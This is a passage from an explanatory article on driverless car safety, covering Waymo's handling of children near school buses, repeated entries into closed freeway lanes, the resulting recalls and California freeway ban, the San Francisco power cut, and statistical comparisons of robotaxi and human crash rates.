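| 10 mph | 2.3 m | 0.8 s | 2.5 m |

To be safe in the worst case at 17 mph, the car would need to stay almost 4 metres from the queue, which is more than the width of a typical lane.

A car that obeyed this limit everywhere would crawl past every row of parked vehicles in a city, which is another form of the freezing robot problem. The alternative is to slow in proportion to the chance that someone is there. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph along a 30-metre queue adds about 3 seconds to the trip. If that delay has a penalty of 0.2, on the earlier scale where a collision has a penalty of 1,000, slowing is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents a collision is above 1 in 5,000. That chance might be one in a million on an ordinary street in the middle of the day, but it could easily be above the threshold when children are on the pavement and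 parents are letting others out of cars. If hitting a child counts as 100 times worse than an ordinary collision, the threshold falls to 1 in 500,000, and the car would slow down on many more streets.

The calculation depends on an estimate of that chance, which the usual tests of predictors don't assess because they score only road users who are already visible. Engineers could use recordings to train a network to make the estimate. Once a child has stepped out from behind a van, the later scans show that someone was there, so the network can be trained on what the car could see a few seconds earlier, such as a school sign, an open car door or a crossing guard. This would take recordings of many school mornings, since few children run out even then.

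Neither agency has reported whether Waymo's software made such an estimate in Santa Monica or slowed the car for the queue. The NTSB's investigations of the crash and the Austin buses have so far produced only preliminary accounts, and Koopman expected the final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months.

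## Waymo cars in closed lanes and at hand-directed junctions

Engineers can write the rules about school buses into the software in advance because they are the same every day, but roadworks, police officers and power cuts replace the usual rules with temporary ones. Cones may close a lane that the car's map shows as open, or an officer may wave drivers through a red light. A driverless car then has to recognise the change and predict how other drivers will respond. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

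### Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California highways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The first mistakes listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.

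On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger, said the car "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

The recall, 26E-035, covered 3,871 vehicles, all those then capable of driverless freeway driving. Some coverage, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), links instead to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

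### What Waymo gave as the cause

Waymo left the field for the cause blank, as it had after the collisions with the towed pickup. It described the defect as the car failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The filing does not mention an outdated map. A map surveyed the day before would show a lane as open if a crew closed it overnight. But the Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo did not explain why the cars lacked that information, if they did. Its remedy includes operational changes to identify such zones better.

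The second fault means that a car could detect the cones and drive between them anyway. Some invented penalties, on the earlier scale where a collision costs 1,000, show how. Suppose a merging lorry has a 1% chance of hitting the car if the car carries on, braking in the lane costs 8 because of the traffic behind, and crossing a line of cones counts as a minor rule violation:

carry on: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

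brake in the lane: 8

move between the cones: 5

The planner chooses the closed lane because the car's sensors have detected nobody there. If it allowed for a 5% chance of hitting a worker or a parked machine further along, the third option's penalty would be 55 and the car would brake. The danger comes from someone who has no predicted path yet, as with a child behind a parked van.

Higher speeds make this worse on a freeway. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 65 mph (29 m/s) needs 60 metres and more than four seconds to stop.

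### Reading a row of cones

A driver sees a row of cones as a barrier, but a car's sensors detect separate small objects with large gaps between them. The US federal manual on traffic control devices lets crews space cones along a closed lane at up to two feet for every mph of the speed limit, or 130 feet (40 metres) on a 65 mph road. The software has to join the cones into a line, work out which side is closed, and override the lane map there. The online mappers that Gu and colleagues tested reached only 30 metres ahead, less than the gap between two such cones, so a car on a freeway needs to see much farther.

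Researchers have had little data on driving through work zones. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built *ROADWork* (2024), a dataset of work zones in American cities, and found that general-purpose detectors did badly on it. Further training on the dataset raised the detectors' average precision, scored out of 100, by about 32 points. They also trained a network to predict from video where a driver would head through a work zone. In 54% of cases, the predicted direction was within half a degree of the real one. Half a degree is about half a metre at 60 metres, so those predictions were accurate enough to keep a car in its lane. The other 46% had larger errors, but a score for direction does not show how many would have taken a car through the cones.

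A car can also combine several weak clues. Suppose one freeway lane in 1,000 is closed at a given moment. The car's cameras detect cones beside 90% of closed lanes and 1% of open ones, where they may be left over from earlier work. The probability that a lane with cones is closed is then

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8%

If the car also detects a closure sign, which it does before 80% of closures and mistakenly before 0.1% of open lanes, the probability that the lane is closed rises to 99%. If it misses the sign, as the Phoenix cars did, the probability is 8%, which is too low to treat the lane as closed but high enough to justify slowing down. Waymo's June update similarly makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

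Other vehicles also give clues, since a lane that everyone is leaving is probably closed. But a driverless car should give little weight to what another car from its own fleet does, because both may make the same mistake.

### Other drivers in a temporary layout

Predictors are least reliable where drivers have to break the normal rules. Cones can direct traffic across a solid line, onto the shoulder or into a lane that usually carries oncoming vehicles. A predictor that favours paths along mapped lanes, as LAMP does, would lower the probability of the path that every driver is about to take. A self-driving car might then predict that the car beside it will stay in a lane that ends in 50 metres, and leave it no room to merge.

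More recordings would help, but roadworks are a small part of what fleets record, and even in *WOD-E2E* they are only one of several kinds of rare situation.

Waymo's public dataset also has no labels for hand signals, so a predictor trained on scenes where an officer directs traffic at a junction would learn from drivers who go through a red light or stop at a green one for no recorded reason. MotionLM's training data has the same problem because it lacks hand waves.

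### Burlingame and Interstate 280

Waymo began installing the June update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update slowed the cars down, improved their recognition of construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles there. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported the return to freeways in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

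Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later figures from Waymo's next recall report. The three cars on 9 November match those that, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed lanes or zones |
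|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Freeways, places not given | 8 |
| 9 November | Burlingame | 3 |

That makes 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. These counts are too limited to judge how well the June update worked, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met in either period, and the recalled fleet had grown from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles. Entries continued after the update, so it was not enough. Fifteen of the 24 entries fell on just three dates, a clustering similar to the two collisions with the same towed pickup.

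By Rivers's account, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. The car briefly moved onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

A traffic break is hard to infer from movement alone. A patrol car weaving slowly between lanes repeatedly leaves a lane empty, and a predictor that extrapolates its path would forecast a gap. A planner could then treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to pass. Human drivers hold back because they recognise the flashing lights and the weaving as an order to everyone behind. Whether Waymo's software made this mistake is unknown, but the Waymo car's move onto the shoulder is consistent with it.

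### California's freeway restriction

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The order covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. He also cited the traffic break and said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May.

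The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto reports that this includes proving the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

Waymo then paused freeway service everywhere. It had offered the service in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). The company is still testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

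Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence of low risk, because the 95% range for the collision rate extends to nearly one in four entries. The DMV has not published a rate either. It bases its argument on the entries recurring after a fix and on the exposure of road workers, who are on foot, often with their backs to the traffic, and rely on drivers to respect the cones. On that reasoning, the DMV did not need to wait for an injury before restricting Waymo on freeways, and Waymo's service on city streets continued.

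### Two recalls in November

Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

The first, 26E-086, covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the defect may, in unusual circumstances, cause a car to enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. At the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix, and in the meantime the cars stay off freeways.

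The second recall concerns manual traffic control, where police or other emergency staff direct vehicles by hand at junctions. It came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car probably moved off once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Its statement that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit applies only to the closed-lane cases.

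Losing sight of someone has caused trouble throughout these cases, but an instruction is different from a position. A pedestrian hidden for three seconds has probably moved, while an order to stop usually still stands. Suppose an officer changes the flow every 30 seconds on average, at unpredictable moments. The probability that an order still applies t seconds after the car last saw the officer is

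p = e^(−t/30)

or 90% after three seconds. If moving off against the order has a 10% chance of causing a collision, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 90, compared with 1 for waiting. It falls below 1 only after 138 seconds. In practice the car would see the officer again, or see the cross traffic stop, long before then. Either is a much better reason to move than the passing of time.

### Recognising hand signals

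Recognizing an officer's gesture usually takes two steps. One network finds the officer's joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, in the camera image or lidar points, and a second network classifies how the joints move over time. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) provides a dataset for the second step, with 250 sequences of 3D skeletons lasting between 16 and 90 seconds. The paper's networks have to classify the gesture at every time step, because a car can't wait until a sequence ends to respond.

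The people in the dataset were actors performing known signals. An officer at a real junction may improvise, hold a torch or stand half hidden behind a van, so a high score on the dataset would not show how often a car obeys correctly in traffic. The car also has to work out whom the officer is addressing, because the same wave can release the left-hand queue and hold everyone else, depending on which way the officer is facing. A planner should also allow for another driver acting on a signal meant for someone else.

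### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, eleven months before the DMV's order, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the street, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the trouble to cars that could not operate without working signals. Waymo's own explanation, in a blog post a few days later, was different. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm its choice before it goes. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, which built up a backlog, and cars that were waiting for an answer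 added to the congestion.

A simple formula shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If N cars each drive for Z minutes between requests, and assistants can answer X requests a minute in total, then once the assistants are fully occupied the average wait is

R = N/X − Z

Suppose 1,000 cars each request help after every five minutes of driving, and 70 assistants take half a minute per answer, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. Each request then takes 1,000/140 − 5, or about 2.1 minutes, and 30% of the cars are standing still at any moment. If the cars drive for ten minutes between requests, they make at most 95 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. Each car then waits about half a minute, and only 5% are standing still. These figures are invented, except for the number of assistants, which Waymo reported for its whole fleet in 2026.

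On an ordinary day, requests from different cars come at different times, so a small staff is enough. A power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once. Waymo responded with an update that tells the cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By the formula, halving the requests removes nearly all of the delay, so reducing them is the right approach. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks at junctions where drivers have to settle the order among themselves and some may not stop, so the cars depend more on their own predictions of who will go first.

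## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the fleet could keep entering closed lanes and passing stopped school buses and still crash less often per mile than human drivers do. Checking this requires crash counts and miles driven for both the driverless cars and human drivers in the same places.

In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), a Waymo-led team including Kusano and Scanlon compared driverless and human crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, sorting the crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a car depends heavily on predicting other drivers. Kusano's earlier study, covering 7.1 million miles, found that the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, and the rate of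 police-reported crashes was 55% lower.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

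| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, so the 95% range for the reduction, which accounts only for chance, runs from 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and excludes cases where it could not get the report. If two of the excluded crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91%.

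Intersection collisions make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's (15 crashes, against 404 expected). Front-to-rear collisions make up 17% of the expected crashes and 48% of Waymo's, although they too are rarer per mile than for human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) found from crash reports that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes are therefore probably other drivers hitting a Waymo car. Some may still begin with a wrong prediction by the Waymo car, because braking for a cut-in that never happens can surprise the driver behind.

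### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles.

A fair benchmark for human drivers counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's mileage includes only its own cars, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate per driver. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the number of crashes per mile as the benchmark would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers.

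Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. Police records therefore contain about 68% of them, and dividing by that share gives the benchmark:

2.56 / 0.68 = 3.77 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate is 0.67. Without the correction, its advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't apply it to airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so the overall result doesn't depend on the correction.

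The last step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive:

benchmark = Σᵢ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Adjusting the human benchmark for where a fleet drives is reasonable, because downtown streets are more dangerous for anyone, but it can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 6.2. A fleet with 3.2 crashes per million miles would then be 48% below its benchmark, even though it crashed as often per mile as the city's average driver.

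San Francisco accounts for 54% of the expected injury crashes but only 30% of the miles, because its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Outside San Francisco, Waymo still had 73% fewer injury crashes than expected.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that Waymo assesses its own safety. Its researchers chose the method, and the company supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. Waymo points out that federal rules require it to report the crashes, that anyone can download the data, and that the method has been peer reviewed.

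A better answer comes from Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Until the rules changed in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police, so the team read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 passed this test. The crashes that passed included 64 of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

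TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is based on 64 Waymo crashes and has a 95% range of about 60% to 76%. The judgements about which crashes people would report are open to dispute, but the team would have had to miss about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as it counted, for the two rates to be equal. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

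Waymo's results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If human drivers there report fewer minor crashes, their crash rate looks lower than it is.

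Another objection, made in a Streetsblog USA headline, is that the average human driver is a low bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair defence of using the average to decide whether robotaxis reduce injuries, but it doesn't settle whether a careful driver would do better than a robotaxi, which was Koopman's question about the Santa Monica crash.

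ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These percentages imply that the newer vehicles had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle, so vehicle age explains only a small part of the difference.

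A robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers, so its injury rate could be lower even if it crashed as often. Waymo responds that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag argument is the stronger one, because the reduction in airbag deployments matches the reduction in injuries.

Waymo's crash figures cover the cars together with the remote staff who advise them, which is the right measure for a passenger or a regulator. But Waymo does not publish how often those staff step in, so nobody outside the company can estimate what the software's crash rate would be without them.

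Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

### Zoox, Cruise, Tesla and Baidu

The IIHS team also counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, some of them with a human supervising. It could not calculate crash rates for either company, because companies do not have to report their mileage to NHTSA and, according to IIHS, only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Zoox's rate would be 10 crashes per million miles if it had driven one million miles, but 1 per million, lower than Waymo's, if it had driven ten million.

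Some mileage data comes from California, where companies report to the state's utilities commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used it to compare fleets in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles, and Waymo about a million. The study's rates for human and automated fleets range from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, many times the IIHS figures, largely because they include minor contacts. Comparing Cruise's rate from one study with Waymo's from another would therefore be meaningless.

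Tesla's taxi service began after the period that IIHS studied. Employees rode in its cars at first, and any crashes they prevented would not appear in its record, so those miles are not comparable with Waymo's. Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, where companies do not report crashes to NHTSA. A fair comparison would also need a benchmark from Chinese police records, adjusted for crashes that drivers there do not report.

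*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. If a fleet has a smaller share of intersection crashes than human drivers do, it is relatively good at intersections. But the mix doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes, because doubling its crashes in every category would leave the mix unchanged.

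### Fatal crashes and the rule of three

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of λ per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n fatal crashes per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

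US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so one fatal crash per 100 million miles is a useful round benchmark. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive 300 million miles to show that its rate is lower than that, and 1.5 billion to show that it is at least 80% lower. At five million miles a week, Waymo would need more than four and a half years to reach 1.5 billion miles from its present total.

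Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small. Its three crashes with serious injury or death set a limit, though. Between none and three of them were fatal, provided that none of the unconfirmed cases was. For one or more events, the rule of three gives way to the exact Poisson limit, which is the highest expected number of crashes that would still produce so few at least 5% of the time:

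| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Poisson limit | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 775 million |

The limit is above the benchmark in every row, so the record does not yet show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, although the large reduction in serious crashes makes this likely.

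Leaving out deaths that were someone else's fault would bias the comparison, unless researchers did the same for human drivers. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo car in the opposite lane and died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's latest figures predate the crash and do not cover Dallas, but its method would count a crash like this because the man touched its car.

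The rule of three also limits what a fleet's record shows about new software. The release that made Waymo's cars misjudge school buses ran on most of the fleet for about nine weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. Even with no serious crashes in those 18 million miles, the serious-crash rate could have been as high as 3/18, or 0.17 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. Most of the 271 million miles come from other versions of the software.

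### What crash rates leave out about prediction

A car can have a low crash rate without predicting well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drinking, distraction and speeding cause 85% of human injury crashes. A car that avoided all of those crashes but had 20% more of the other crashes than an attentive driver would have 0.15 × 1.2 = 18% of the human rate, which is Waymo's result. Its advantage could then come entirely from avoiding drinking, distraction and speeding, even if it predicted other road users less well than an attentive person does. A car with an excellent predictor could have the same crash rate, so distinguishing the two cases would require records of what the software predicted.

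Crash rates also leave out most wrong predictions, since few of them end in a collision. Two fleets could each crash once per million miles even if one made 1,000 serious prediction errors in that distance and the other made 10, as long as emergency braking prevented 999 crashes in the first fleet and nine in the second. The first fleet would need a better predictor and the second would need better protection against its errors, but their crash rates wouldn't show this difference. If the first fleet's braking became slightly less reliable and prevented 998 crashes instead of 999, its crash rate would double.

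Some of the failures near schools and on freeways do not affect Waymo's figures. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo reported no collisions when its cars passed stopped school buses. Those passes therefore add nothing to the crash count. Entries into closed freeway lanes would not count even if a car had hit something, because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a collision between two vehicles behind it after it brakes without reason.

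The largest gap in Waymo's record is rare situations. If a situation comes up once in a million miles, Waymo's cars have met it about 271 times. If they never crashed in it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the chance of a crash each time. If it comes up once in 100 million miles, they have met it about three times, and even with no crashes the risk could still be as high as 63%. Waymo's five areas have no appreciable snowfall, so its record contains almost no evidence about snow. Waymo had driven roughly ten million driverless miles when its cars met one rare situation, the pickup on tow in Phoenix, and both cars known to have met it hit the pickup.
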